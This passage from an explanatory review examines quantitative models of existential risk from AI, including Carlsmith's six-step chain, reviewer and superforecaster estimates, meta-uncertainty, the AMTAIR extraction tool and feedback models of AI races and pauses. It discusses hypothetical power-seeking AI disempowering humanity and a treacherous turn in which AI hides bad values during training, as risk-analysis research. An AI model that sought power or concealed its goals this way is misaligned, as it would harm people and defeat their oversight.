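Open Philanthropy, the funder that employed Carlsmith at the time, asked other researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities. The questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked for rough numbers on "imprecisely operationalized claims". The median result among the reviewers in the MTAIR model is 9.15%, but the results vary enormously. A few reviewers have no result because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem.

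Rohin Shah, co-author of the 2019 diagram of disagreements, tried the same exercise before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. According to the Alignment Newsletter, Shah got 3%, then closer to 4% after reconsidering the fourth proposition. Shah was more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies, but considered the difference tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the questions to 21 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. Their median estimates were higher than Carlsmith's for the first three propositions (80%, 90% and 58%) and much lower for the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). They thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people would build dangerous systems, but doubted that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of power. They also doubted that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe,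 which Carlsmith had treated as nearly certain.

The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, although their six medians multiply to only 0.2%. This gap is not necessarily a mistake, because the person in the middle on one question may be at an extreme on another, so the median of a group's products can differ from the product of its medians. Carlsmith did not move his own estimate far towards theirs, saying that he did not find the arguments in their reviews very persuasive and that their record on long-term questions was less proven.

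The MTAIR team used the disagreement among Carlsmith's original reviewers as an input. It calls a probability distribution over such estimates "meta-uncertainty". To build one, the model first converts each reviewer's probability p into log odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39 and 20% becomes −1.39, with no upper or lower limit. The model calculates the variance of the reviewers' log odds on a question, represents opinion as a bell curve with that variance, and converts the curve back into probabilities. The result is a logit-normal distribution. If three reviewers answered 20%, 50% and 80%, the fitted curve would have a median of 50% and put about a sixth of opinion above 80%. Using log odds keeps the curve between 0% and 100%, whereas a bell curve fitted directly to the probabilities could extend beyond those limits.

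The model then draws a value for each proposition and multiplies the six, many times over. The published charts use different settings, so their figures are not interchangeable:

| Output | Settings | Probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Table of reviewers' results | Point estimates, no fitted distribution | Median of 9.15% |
| Exceedance chart | Median of all reviewers, with the reviewers' spread | 10% of the distribution is above 17%, and 5% is above 27% |
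| Cumulative chart | Selected experts, with a fitted spread | Half of the distribution is below 1%, and 10% is above 15% |
| Probability bands | Carlsmith's estimates, with a spread that increases from zero | Median falls from 5% to about 0.75% |

The tail figures are shares of a fitted curve, though the team describes them as shares of experts. With only about a dozen reviewers, 5% of them would be less than one person.

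The fall from 9.15% to under 1% also does not mean that the typical reviewer became more optimistic. The table keeps each reviewer's six answers together, but for the cumulative chart the model draws each answer separately, so it can combine one reviewer's confidence about alignment with another's fears about incentives. The wider spread alone also lowers the median.

### Why more uncertainty lowers the median

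In this example, a catastrophe requires two events. Each event has a probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, the two values are equally likely, and learning one event's probability tells you nothing about the other's. The third column below shows the possible results. The last column is for a different situation, in which people survive only if both events happen.

| Values of the two factors | Chance of this case | Risk if catastrophe needs both | Risk if survival needs both |
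|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.2 | 25% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| One of each | 50% | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Both 0.8 | 25% | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| **Mean** | | **0.25** | **0.75** |
| **Median** | | **0.16** | **0.84** |

If both factors were known to be 0.5, the risk of a catastrophe that needs both would be 0.25. Uncertainty about the factors leaves the mean risk at 0.25 but lowers the median to 0.16. If one factor is low, a high value for the other cannot fully make up for it, because the product can never exceed the lower factor. The mean stays at 0.25 because a few cases with very high risk offset the low ones.

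The general rule for two uncertain factors x and y is:

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

E is the mean, and cov(x, y) is the covariance, which measures how much x and y vary together. The MTAIR model treats the six distributions as independent, so every covariance is zero. The team acknowledges this is probably wrong. If the two factors in the example were always both low or both high, the mean risk would be 0.34 instead of 0.25. Someone who expects alignment to be hard may well also expect corrections to fail, but the model leaves out that connection when it samples from the fitted curves.

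In the model, the mean falls slightly as the spread increases only because the team holds each input's median fixed. With a very wide spread, the mean of every input would move towards 50%, and six inputs of 50% multiply to less than 2%. Holding each input's mean fixed instead removes the effect.

The arithmetic mean is the right average to use for a decision. If an insurer thinks a building is equally likely to have a 1% or a 49% chance of burning down, the expected loss is 25% of the building's value. The geometric mean, the square root of the two probabilities' product, is only 7%, and an insurer who charged 7% of the value would lose money on average.

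*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder, reports a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts to some degree. The survey adapted Carlsmith's questions, but assumed that somebody invents AGI and set no 2070 deadline. Multiplying the average answers gave the essay's headline result, an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI.

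Bates then drew one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%. About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and around 5% had a risk of 50% or more. Bates called 1.6% the best estimate of the risk and concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

The second claim follows if the model is right and the spread of answers is a fair guide to which world we live in. The first does not follow even then, because independent draws leave the ordinary mean at about 18.7%. The simulation shows how unevenly the risk might be distributed, not that the risk is ten times smaller. Bates also gives the pessimistic reading, that anyone who learned we are not in a low-risk world would have to become much more worried than before.

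The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humanity has seen no aliens. The effect is real in that setting. If a coin toss decides whether a galaxy contains ten billion other civilisations or none, the average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that the galaxy is empty. The paper estimates the chance that the number of other civilisations is zero, whereas Carlsmith's model produces a probability directly, so uncertainty about that probability has to be averaged over.

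The spread can still show where research would be most useful. Bates compared simulated worlds with a risk below 3% to those with a risk above 35%. One of the clearest differences was on the question of containment, or whether a misbehaving AI's power would grow until it disempowered nearly everyone. Answering that question would help a funder more than a slightly better estimate of the average risk.

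### Which outcome needs many things to go right?

In the last column of the table, the median risk rises from 0.75 to 0.84, so uncertainty seems to make the world more dangerous. The arithmetic is the same, but survival is now the outcome that needs both factors. The researcher Nate Soares argues that AI risk works this way because many groups are trying to build AGI, any of them could cause the catastrophe, and somebody has to build a safe system and use it quickly to end the danger. Carlsmith's chain is the reverse, because failure at any one of the six steps prevents this kind of catastrophe.

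Soares's view differs from Carlsmith's in substance. Carlsmith also wrote the six propositions as reasons for hope, but this still gave a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe because rewording the propositions doesn't change the probability. A model in which survival requires six successes has different premises. If each of six steps has a 60% chance, the risk of catastrophe is about 5% when catastrophe requires all six steps and about 95% when survival requires them.

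The writer Holden Karnofsky has argued that people might muddle through without a complete plan, a possibility that a list of necessary successes would rule out. The MTAIR team thinks the choice of frame is uncertain and depends partly on how hard alignment is and how fast AI develops. It suggested running both kinds of model side by side, but the published version contains only Carlsmith's, so users cannot give any weight to Soares's structure.

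Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses models in which doom requires every layer of protection to fail, like holes lining up in slices of Swiss cheese. Someone with no reason to prefer one answer over another might assign them equal odds at each layer. Grossi argues that the relationships between the layers then make doom more likely than it first appears.

### Weighing the chain against outside views

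The MTAIR team did not want the result to rest on one detailed story, so it added "outside views", which compare AI risk with broader classes of events or predictions. It discusses five:

- People might lose power to a more intelligent "second species", as other animals lost it to humans.
- Past arguments that humanity was about to end have often been wrong.
- It would be surprising if this century were the most important in history, although economic growth is already unusually fast.
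- Long-term predictions have a poor record, especially when they rest on abstract concepts.
- Forecasters often overestimate the effects of new technologies.

One reason for the second point is "sleepwalk bias", in which a warning that disaster will follow unless people act can turn into a prediction that they won't act. But people can avert disaster, as the Cold War rivals did when they avoided nuclear war despite their hostility.

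Users estimate the risk implied by the outside-view arguments alone, from 0 (no risk) to 1 (certain catastrophe). They then choose how much weight to give the chain. The outside view has a fixed weight of 1, so giving the chain a weight of 3 makes it count three times as much. In an ordinary weighted average, a 5% risk from the chain and a 1% risk from the outside view would then give 4%. Users can also weight individual reviewers and the model's two groups of outside-view arguments.

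The five arguments do not enter the calculation directly. Dashed arrows show that they should influence the user's thinking, but the user has to turn them into numbers. This is hard because some of the arguments are about how reliable forecasts are, not how dangerous AI is. If long-term forecasts are usually wrong, forecasts of safety are suspect too, so a poor forecasting record is no reason to enter a number close to zero.

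At a later workshop, fellows from the research programme PIBBSS suggested raising the outside view's weight from the model's default to equal that of the chain, which would lower the 4% in the example to 3%. They also noted that financial markets had not behaved as though transformative AI was close.

### Vague terms and merged scenarios

The workshop participants had more serious complaints about the six propositions. They found "advanced capabilities" too vague and wanted it split into separate, measurable skills, such as hacking or spreading propaganda. The order in which AI systems acquire these skills might matter. If the systems understand their strategic situation before they can plan well, clumsy attempts at manipulation could serve as a warning. A system that is highly capable but a poor planner might still design and release a biological weapon.

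Forecasts of other milestones do not solve the problem. Most published forecasts concern AGI or transformative AI, whereas APS is about planning and the skills relevant to a takeover. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of AGI by then. Entering the AGI forecast in the model's first slider instead of the APS forecast would halve the result.

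The third proposition caused particular trouble because, even if alignment is hard, some developers may succeed, and their systems could help defend against misaligned ones. The participants suggested separating the chance that somebody builds a misaligned system from the difficulty of building an aligned one. Without that distinction, the later estimates have to cover very different scenarios.

Suppose half of the worlds that reach the fourth proposition have aligned AI defenders. Misaligned systems cause $1 trillion of damage in 30% of the defended worlds and 90% of the undefended ones, or 60% overall. Among the worlds that suffer this damage, they disempower humanity in 10% of the defended ones and 50% of the undefended ones. The correct answer to the fifth question is then 40%, not the simple average of 30%, because three quarters of the damaged worlds were undefended. A user has to make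 this adjustment mentally, and the model has no slider for defenders.

The $1 trillion threshold also fits some scenarios badly. In a quiet takeover, people might hand power to a system that acquires everything legally and does little visible damage until it is too late. Participants were unsure whether to count money spent on defence as damage.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions how much misalignment the argument requires. An AI that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is misaligned, but it has no evident reason to take over the world. Carlsmith and others rely on the instrumental convergence thesis. Thorstad replies that money, like power, helps with many goals, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. The argument therefore requires AI systems that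 care so little about harm to humans that they would accept humanity's disempowerment to gain power.

This is a good reason to ask for more than evidence of minor faults before raising the third and fourth estimates. Thorstad's evidence that advanced systems will be more moderate is weaker. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave sensible reasons. This reply shows that a system can recognise the right answer, but it is weak evidence of how the system would act with real power and a strong incentive to do otherwise.

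The participants' broadest complaint was that the chain leaves out structural risks. The product of its probabilities would be zero if no APS system ever sought power, even if states used obedient AI systems to destroy each other, as in MTAIR's "Extreme Moloch". *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* puts the total risk of existential catastrophe related to AGI at about 12%, and attributes half of it to routes other than loss of control. If that is roughly right, even a perfect estimate of Carlsmith's chain would leave out much of the risk.

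### Probability, belief and ignorance

Some critics accept such estimates as research but object to governments using them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that banned the open release of AI models, for example, would owe an explanation to the companies and users it restricted. They could use the MTAIR model to see which assumptions produce a probability, but that would not give them a reason to accept those assumptions.

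Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes reporting ignorance separately. Imagine a die with six faces, of which you have seen three. One has a star and two are blank. Lohn describes this evidence with three numbers that add up to 1:

- certainty that a star will come up: C = 1/6
- certainty that it won't: N = 2/6
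- ignorance: I = 3/6

"Belief" in a star is C, or 17%. Its "Plausibility" is 1 − N, or 67%, since four faces might have stars. Lohn calculates the probability from the faces you have seen, as C / (C + N), which is 33%. This is only one option, and assuming that each hidden face is equally likely to be starred or blank would give 42%.

A single probability can conceal very different states of knowledge. In one study, a group of sceptics put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1%, and a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that it is mathematically possible for both groups to have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics have a good deal of evidence against it and the concerned group has almost none either way. This is not a finding about the two groups, whose stated reasons suggest that they did disagree about the case for catastrophe.

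The meaning of the missing percentage matters even more when an analyst combines experts' estimates. Lohn gives an example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The other 85% and 80% could represent either ignorance or certainty that there will be no catastrophe. The analyst can also choose between two standard rules for handling conflict between experts. Dempster's rule spreads the conflicting part over the remaining answers, while Yager's counts it as ignorance.

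| What the rest of each expert's answer means | Rule | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. Carlsmith's reviewers had all read the same report, so neither rule would suit their estimates. For shared evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works rather like an average and does not treat every new opinion as new evidence.

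Lohn concedes that the choice of rule can produce strange and varied results, and that Belief and Plausibility are as hard to estimate as probability. Lohn's more modest practical recommendation is that policymakers keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against it. The MTAIR sliders do not record the strength of the evidence on either side. An expert who chooses 50% after years of study and a newcomer who chooses 50% because they have no idea enter the same value, unless they also use the meta-uncertainty setting.

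### Many narrow questions or one broad one

A 2026 exchange on an online forum concerned a model of AI-assisted cyberattacks similar to the one in Jackson and colleagues' review. The model's builders ask experts narrow questions, such as how likely a given type of attacker is to succeed with a given technique against a given target, and combine the answers into an estimate of the damage. A critic thought it would be more accurate to show experts the AI system and ask them directly how much damage it would do in a year.

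The builders replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer and agree on them more readily. They cited studies from 1988 to 1996 in which detailed questions produced better estimates, but admitted that the results might not apply to AI. A detailed model also shows where the risk comes from, which helps people choose safeguards. Experts answering one broad question may each have a different scenario in mind.

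The critic did not see easier agreement as an advantage, and argued that experts who agree on every narrow question but not on the total must disagree about how the pieces fit together. The model builders' choices about how to combine the answers obscure that disagreement. The cyberattack model also left out reactions that could greatly change the total: profitable attacks attract more attackers, and heavy losses lead defenders to spend more. An expert who gives one overall estimate can at least try to account for these reactions.

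The builders agreed that their fixed structure was probably the model's biggest drawback, but doubted that experts would handle the reactions any better in their heads. They hoped to ask both broad and detailed questions in future, and to use the broad answers to find where the detailed model was unrealistic. They had not yet done this because of a lack of time and the cost of paying experts.

Bates had already asked survey respondents for both kinds of estimate. Their average direct estimate of the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI was 23.2%, while multiplying their average answers for the separate steps gave 18.7%. Among the self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The direct estimates may be higher because they include routes that the steps leave out, or because people find it hard to multiply six probabilities in their heads. The survey data cannot distinguish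 between these explanations, and there is no record of past catastrophes to show which method is more accurate.

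## Where the boxes and arrows come from

Someone has to choose a map's boxes and decide how they connect before anyone can enter a probability. Most people who have mapped AI risk made these choices themselves, after reading other people's arguments. A group of experts can also draw a map together, or a language model can extract one from a written argument.

### MTAIR's reading and its planned interviews

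The MTAIR team took its hypotheses mainly from published work on AI safety and invited outside researchers to comment on its posts. The posts explain which debate each module comes from, so the map's sources are fairly easy to trace. But because the team relied on published work, an argument nobody had written down was unlikely to appear on the map. Comments could only partly correct this, since most people who read a long series about AI risk already take the subject seriously.

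The team therefore planned to interview experts as well. The usual procedure is to show experts the diagram, correct it, ask them for a probability at each node, average the answers and simulate the outcomes. The team thought it was too early for this because experts disagreed about the structure of the problem and even about its vocabulary. Asking when HLMI will arrive is unhelpful if respondents understand the term differently or reject the concept. The team wanted to understand the debates first, rather than find a "correct" answer to questions that rest on disputed assumptions.

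Its main method was pile sorting, which it adapted from sociology and anthropology:

1. The interviewer gives a participant a set of movable cards, each with a term related to AI or AI safety.
2. The participant groups the cards in whatever way seems useful, explaining their choices and doubts aloud.
3. The participant adds cards for missing terms, and copies any card that belongs in more than one group.
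4. The interviewer asks what the terms mean to the participant, why certain cards are together, how the groups relate, and whether other people would agree.
5. The team keeps the final arrangement and its notes, and compares them with those from other participants.

One participant might put "deception" next to "training errors", for example, while another might put it next to "influence-seeking". They may disagree about whether better training would solve the problem. Asking them how probable deception is would not reveal that disagreement. Piles have no arrows, so the team would still have had to decide which concepts cause or predict others. It had also not worked out how to summarise the results, except by describing the conversations at length.

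Choosing the experts was another problem. AI safety researchers are the obvious people to ask about the field's own concepts, but a question about learning or evolution may need a cognitive scientist or an evolutionary biologist. Someone good at proposing explanations may forecast less well than a generalist with a strong track record. The team most wanted the views of the leading researchers, who are also the busiest.

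Technical terms can also bias the sample, because the people who can answer a question about mesa-optimizers are mostly those who already worry about them. In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, 20 know the term, and 15 of those 20 expect mesa-optimizers to emerge. Of the other 80, 20 would agree if someone explained the idea to them. A survey of only those who know the term would find 75% agreement, compared with 35% for the whole group.

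The team had tested its methods only internally when it described these plans, and there seems to be no published record of pile-sorting sessions with outside experts. The 2023 Analytica model instead used the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers, who had responded to his six propositions but had not been asked to draw a structure of their own.

### A map based on 25 interviews

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose that experts supply both the boxes and the arrows. The aim is to find "canaries", early signs that AI is about to change society. A canary is a milestone that makes many others possible, or a bottleneck that developers must pass to reach an important milestone.

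In this method, researchers first ask experts to name milestones, then bring experts together to connect the milestones, and finally look for the canaries. An arrow from A to B means, at a minimum, that progress on A allows further progress on B. The experts might each draw a map and then combine their maps in a discussion, or draw one together, voting if they cannot agree.

Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated the method with a map of the path to HLMI, which they define as AI that matches an average adult on the cognitive measures required for economically relevant tasks. The boxes came from a separate study, for which Cremer had interviewed 25 experts in fields such as computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience about what prevented the machine learning methods of the time from reaching HLMI. Each limitation they named became a milestone. This is a sensible way to use expertise,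 because researchers know the limitations of their methods better than they can predict when a distant technology will arrive.

The 25 experts did not draw or approve the arrows, however. Cremer and Whittlestone drew them alone and call the result far from definitive. They identified three possible canaries:

- **Flexible representations.** The AI can separate an input into abstract parts and recombine them. This might support grammar, mathematical reasoning, the formation of concepts and flexible memory.
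- **Flexible memory.** The AI can store, recognise and reuse knowledge. This might allow it to keep learning from changing data and to revise old interpretations.
- **Positing unobservables.** The AI can use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention. This might in turn help it to reason about causes.

The number of arrows leaving a box depends partly on how finely the mapmaker divides the other boxes. If someone splits "mathematical reasoning" into arithmetic and proof, the box for flexible representations gets another arrow, even though the technology hasn't changed. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that poorly understood milestones probably consist of several smaller ones, and that later revisions could produce different canaries.

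A real workshop would have helped to test the arrows, but voting on them one at a time can produce a map that none of the experts believes in. Suppose one expert thinks that memory enables abstraction and abstraction enables planning. A second thinks that abstraction enables planning and planning enables memory. A third thinks that planning enables memory and memory enables abstraction. Each arrow gets two votes out of three, so the group's map includes all three arrows and forms a closed loop.

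The paper's other illustration, on election manipulation, is entirely hypothetical but shows how different the relevant experts could be. Researchers would first ask people who run online influence campaigns what technical limits still hold them back. If the interviewees said that voters soon notice they are talking to a bot, a workshop of language-processing specialists, developmental linguists and evolutionary biologists would map the skills a more convincing bot needs.

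Even an accurate canary is useful only if it gives enough time to act before the development it warns of. A map of milestones might also speed up AI development by showing researchers what to work on next. Cremer and Whittlestone accept this risk because they think the chance to debate and shape AI's effects in advance outweighs it. They also admit that a mistaken map could direct attention to the wrong research. But they expect the guesses of individual scholars, which might otherwise guide policy, to be wrong more often. They would also rather monitor some false warning signs than miss a real one.

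### From a written argument to a Bayesian network

Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, tries to automate the kind of work the MTAIR team did by hand. The system, called AMTAIR, works as follows:

1. Software converts an article into plain text and selects the parts that contain arguments.
2. A language model lists the variables and decides which ones influence which. It writes the result in ArgDown, a notation with one claim on each line and causes indented below their effects.
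3. A person can check this structure before any numbers are added.
4. A program generates questions about the probability of each node, both overall and for every combination of its direct causes.
5. A language model answers the questions. Meyer calls the structure with its probabilities BayesDown.
6. Another program turns BayesDown into a Bayesian network and draws an interactive diagram, in which colours run from red for unlikely nodes to green for likely ones.

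Separating the structure from the numbers lets a reviewer find a missing cause without first checking dozens of probabilities. It also helps because two readers may agree on which causal links an author is claiming but disagree about what probability "likely" means.

One of Meyer's examples shows how the second step can drop an important condition. The passage argues that general AI will probably lead to rapid self-improvement, which could produce power-seeking systems, and that such systems threaten humanity if nobody has solved alignment. The extracted map is a chain of four boxes, from general AI to existential risk, with no box for alignment, so someone using it to assess safety research would have nowhere to enter the research's effect.

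The notation also doesn't allow loops. The instructions tell the language model to capture any feedback in the text without using loops. If an article describes a self-reinforcing race, the model has to leave out an arrow or express the feedback another way.

The numbers can also be inconsistent. Meyer's simplest test is a standard textbook example about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. Seven probabilities determine all the others in this network, but AMTAIR asks 18 questions, so the answers can contradict one another. In the published result, rain has a probability of 20%, and the sprinkler runs 1% of the time when it rains and 40% of the time when it doesn't. The sprinkler should therefore run about 32% of the time overall, but the table gives 45%. For wet grass, the table gives 32% instead of about 45%. The two results appear to have been swapped. Meyer checked that each pair of probabilities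 adds up to 100%, but this check would not reveal the mistake.

### The test on Carlsmith's report

In its main test, AMTAIR turned Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI into a network with 23 nodes and 29 arrows, and generated more than 100 probability questions. Carlsmith's main estimate contains only six probabilities, so the language model had to infer most of the answers. For example, it estimated a 90% chance that developers would deploy a potentially misaligned system if they had strong incentives and the AI was deceptive, and a 30% chance if neither was true.

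It is unclear how much of this came from Carlsmith. The first prompt instructs the language model to reveal the author's reasoning without evaluating or improving it. The second instructs it to "estimate" probabilities and includes the questions and the extracted structure, but has no place for the original text. Unless Meyer supplied the report separately, the model could have gotten Carlsmith's figures only from its training.

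A published excerpt of the result also contains an error. It puts the probability of human disempowerment at 20.8%, and the probability that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe at 95%. Together these imply a risk of about 20%, but the excerpt gives 5%. Disempowerment requires the first five of Carlsmith's propositions, whose probabilities multiply to 5.4%. The language model seems to have given disempowerment the probability that belongs to the first three, which is exactly 20.8%.

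Meyer reports several measures of accuracy in an appendix, including a structural "F1 score" of about 0.75 to 0.80 for well-structured arguments. This score combines the share of the software's map that matches the experts' map with the share of the experts' map that the software finds. If the experts' map has 29 arrows, a score of 0.76 could mean that the software found 22 of them, missed seven and added seven that the experts' map doesn't have. Performance was about 20% lower on informal blog posts, which matters because much of the debate about AI risk takes place on blogs.

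The extracted probabilities were within 15 percentage points of experts' estimates in 70% of cases. Even small errors compound when a model multiplies its inputs. Lowering each of Carlsmith's six estimates by 15 points would reduce the result from 5% to 0.8%, and raising each by 15 points, capped at 100%, would increase it to 18%.

The basis for these accuracy figures is weak. Meyer does not give the number of texts tested or a separate score for Carlsmith's report. In the main part of the thesis, Meyer says that comprehensive validation is still to come, and mentions 70% to 80% structural accuracy as a level at which the system could be useful, not as a result. The tests used GPT-4 and Claude models from May 2025 or earlier. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to what the method could achieve now.

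Human extraction is also an imperfect standard. Johannes and Jelena Meyer independently extracted maps by hand, including one from a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen about how near-term AI might increase existential risk. They agreed on roughly 85% of the main causal relationships and 70% of the nodes. The probabilities they assigned correlated at only about 0.6, and some differed by up to 30 percentage points. The paper gave few numbers, so they had to interpret phrases such as "may intensify".

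*Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (2025) describes a more general method that uses two language models. One proposes connections between variables, and the other looks for inconsistencies and hidden common causes. A second model could catch an error like the misplaced 20.8%. But the paper treats the models as two independent experts, which is doubtful when they have learned from much of the same text. The models also draw on their own knowledge, so a map of AI risk made this way would not show what any particular author believes.

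### Speed, traceability and missing views

| | Small team reading the literature | Group of experts | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | MTAIR | The workshops that Cremer and Whittlestone propose | AMTAIR |
| Time | 200 to 400 expert-hours per model, by Meyer's estimate | Unknown, but includes interviews and at least one workshop | Minutes per article, plus human checking |
| Can a reader trace the content? | Usually, through the team's explanations | Only if the organisers record reasons and dissent | The structure can be compared with the article, but many numbers cannot |
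| Whose views are missing? | People outside the literature the team read | People who were not invited, or who lost a vote | People who have not written their argument down clearly |

The difference in speed is smaller than it looks, because Meyer's estimate for MTAIR includes consulting experts, collecting probabilities and checking the model, whereas the figure for AMTAIR covers only the automated part. A fairer comparison uses the Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen paper, which took each human reader four to six hours. Meyer says in one chapter that AMTAIR processed the same paper in under two minutes, but an appendix describes this as what the system would do. Even so, automated extraction could make it practical to map hundreds of articles and update a map when an author publishes a new version.

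Speed makes traceability more important, because nobody will read hundreds of articles to check the maps. BayesDown keeps a short description of each node, which helps, but it has no field for the page or sentence the node came from and no label showing whether a probability came from the author or the language model. Both would be simple to add and would let a reviewer start with the least certain numbers.

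None of the three methods gives much of a role to people who are neither experts nor authors. Meyer replies to this objection by pointing to the interactive diagram, which lets people explore a model without knowing the mathematics. That would help them understand an expert's view, but not add their own. Cremer and Whittlestone want the public to debate what should happen once a canary appears. By then, experts have chosen the milestones, and somebody has decided which event to watch for. Cremer and Whittlestone recognise this and suggest that the people affected could help choose the event.

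### A faithful map of a mistaken argument

AMTAIR's accuracy scores measure how closely its maps match other readers' interpretations of the same text, not whether the text is right. A language model could perfectly extract both Bostrom's argument for a treacherous turn and Goertzel's argument that an AI with bad values would soon reveal them, even though the two predictions could not both be correct about the same AI.

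Extracting more arguments does not solve this. If ten articles repeat Bostrom's reasoning, accurate maps of them will agree, but together they may contain no more evidence than one map would. Meyer suggests that future systems could produce "consensus models" that give more weight to credible and widely cited authors. Such models would show what influential researchers believe, but they could also count a popular mistake many times. Meyer also recognises the risk that authors might learn to write arguments that the software extracts favourably.

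A faithful map can still make an argument easier to test. Meyer found that when AMTAIR failed to identify whether one claim supported another, the original text was often ambiguous too. The author can then clarify the claim, and other researchers can look for evidence about that arrow. For example, an experiment on whether AI systems hide bad behaviour during training would provide evidence relevant to the dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel, which a more accurate extraction of either man's argument would not do.

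The same caution applies to policy calculations. In Meyer's example, a law requires developers to prove that a system is safe before they deploy it. The chance of deploying a misaligned system falls from 70% to between 10% and 20%, and the risk of existential catastrophe falls from about 5% to 1.2%. Nearly all of that reduction comes from Meyer's assumption that certification would be 80% to 90% effective. Meyer based that figure on similar rules in other fields, and Carlsmith's argument provides no evidence for it, however accurately the argument was extracted.

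## Feedback diagrams of the AI race and its regulation

The MTAIR map and the networks that AMTAIR extracts cannot contain closed loops, so they cannot show two developers who each speed up because the other did. Causal loop diagrams and stock-and-flow models can, but few people seem to have published any about AI. Most of the detailed work on the race is game theory, which expresses the same causal links as payoffs. The two most important links run from falling behind to taking less care and from perceived danger to slowing down, but either cause can also have the opposite effect.

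### Support for regulation

Koessler and Schuett reproduce a causal map that Losi drew in 2023 to find feedback loops in AI regulation. They single out one arrow, on which ineffective regulation reduces support for new regulation. What follows from it depends on the rest of the loop. Suppose that support leads to more rules and that some of them are badly made:

support for regulation → (+) number of rules → (+) ineffective rules → (−) support for regulation

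This loop is balancing, so a burst of hasty lawmaking uses up the support that produced it. But suppose that support mainly pays for skilled regulators:

support for regulation → (+) funding for regulators → (+) effectiveness of the rules → (+) support for regulation

This loop is reinforcing and can run in either direction. A regulator that succeeds early gets more money and succeeds again, while one that fails early may never recover. These are only two simple ways to complete Losi's arrow, but they lead to different advice. Legislators should pass fewer hasty rules if those are the problem, but if regulators lack money, legislators should fund them properly before judging the results.

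Koessler and Schuett think causal maps are particularly useful for studying competition. They suggest that an AI company map the effects of external audits. The map might show whether to announce an audit in advance and whether the auditors should publish their findings. A company can also ask forecasters about a single arrow, such as the one from its own release to its rivals' speed. OpenAI did something similar before it released GPT-4, when the professional forecasters it consulted predicted, among other things, that delaying the launch would reduce competitive pressure.

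### A stock-and-flow model of a pause

*Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* describes a simulation that WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues built in 2026 at AI Safety Camp, a research training programme. They began with plain-English stories about how AI development, public harm and regulation affect one another. Some of them looked for research that supported or contradicted the stories, while others drew the connections. The team then converted the drawing into equations in Insight Maker, an online simulation tool.

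The model has three layers. "Reality" contains the technology and the market, "Perception" contains present harms and future risks, and "Response" contains the politics. Written out with signs, its main loops are roughly these:

- **Acceleration (reinforcing):** AI capabilities → (+) better research tools and more investment → (+) AI capabilities
- **Public reaction (balancing):** AI capabilities → (+) harm and loss of control → (+) public grievance → (+) regulation → (−) AI capabilities
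- **Industry influence (reinforcing):** AI capabilities → (+) economic dependence on AI → (+) lobbying against a pause → (−) regulation → (−) AI capabilities

Safety research adds another path to the diagram. More capable AI helps researchers study and control AI systems, but it also makes those systems harder to control. Better control leads to fewer alarming failures. With less public grievance, regulation is weaker and capabilities grow faster. In this model, successful safety research reduces the pressure for a pause. That may be harmless if the systems really are under control, but not if the research fixes only the visible failures.

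Activists help turn harm into regulation faster, and vested interests obstruct that process. The team also describes subtler obstacles: voluntary commitments can make binding rules seem unnecessary, and companies can narrow the meaning of "safety" to minor problems. Competition between countries appears mainly as an argument that crowds safety out of political debate. None of the main loops, as the team describes them, includes a rival's reaction to a pause, which is a serious omission in a model meant to help people achieve one.

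Users can adjust some parameters with sliders and the others by editing the model. Most quantities run from 0 to 1. For AI capabilities, 1 means "full AGI", and many of the model's assumptions no longer hold at that point. Because of this scale, the team has to represent accidents as a smooth "incident rate", although public anger often follows a single dramatic event.

The team's main finding is that a signal weakens and is delayed at every step from harm to regulation. To illustrate with invented numbers, if there are five steps and each passes on 70% of the concern it receives, only 17% reaches the regulator. If the public overreacts at one step and amplifies the concern by half instead, 36% gets through. The team therefore sees value in seemingly mild transparency laws, which could speed up the government's response to the next incident, and in politicians who act before voters demand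 it.

### When a limit catches up with growth

A smaller model by the same team asks when regulation, or any other limiter, can stop a process that feeds on itself. The post gives the results in words. This pair of equations reproduces them:

growth of capacity = a × (capacity − limiter)

growth of limiter = k × (capacity − limiter)

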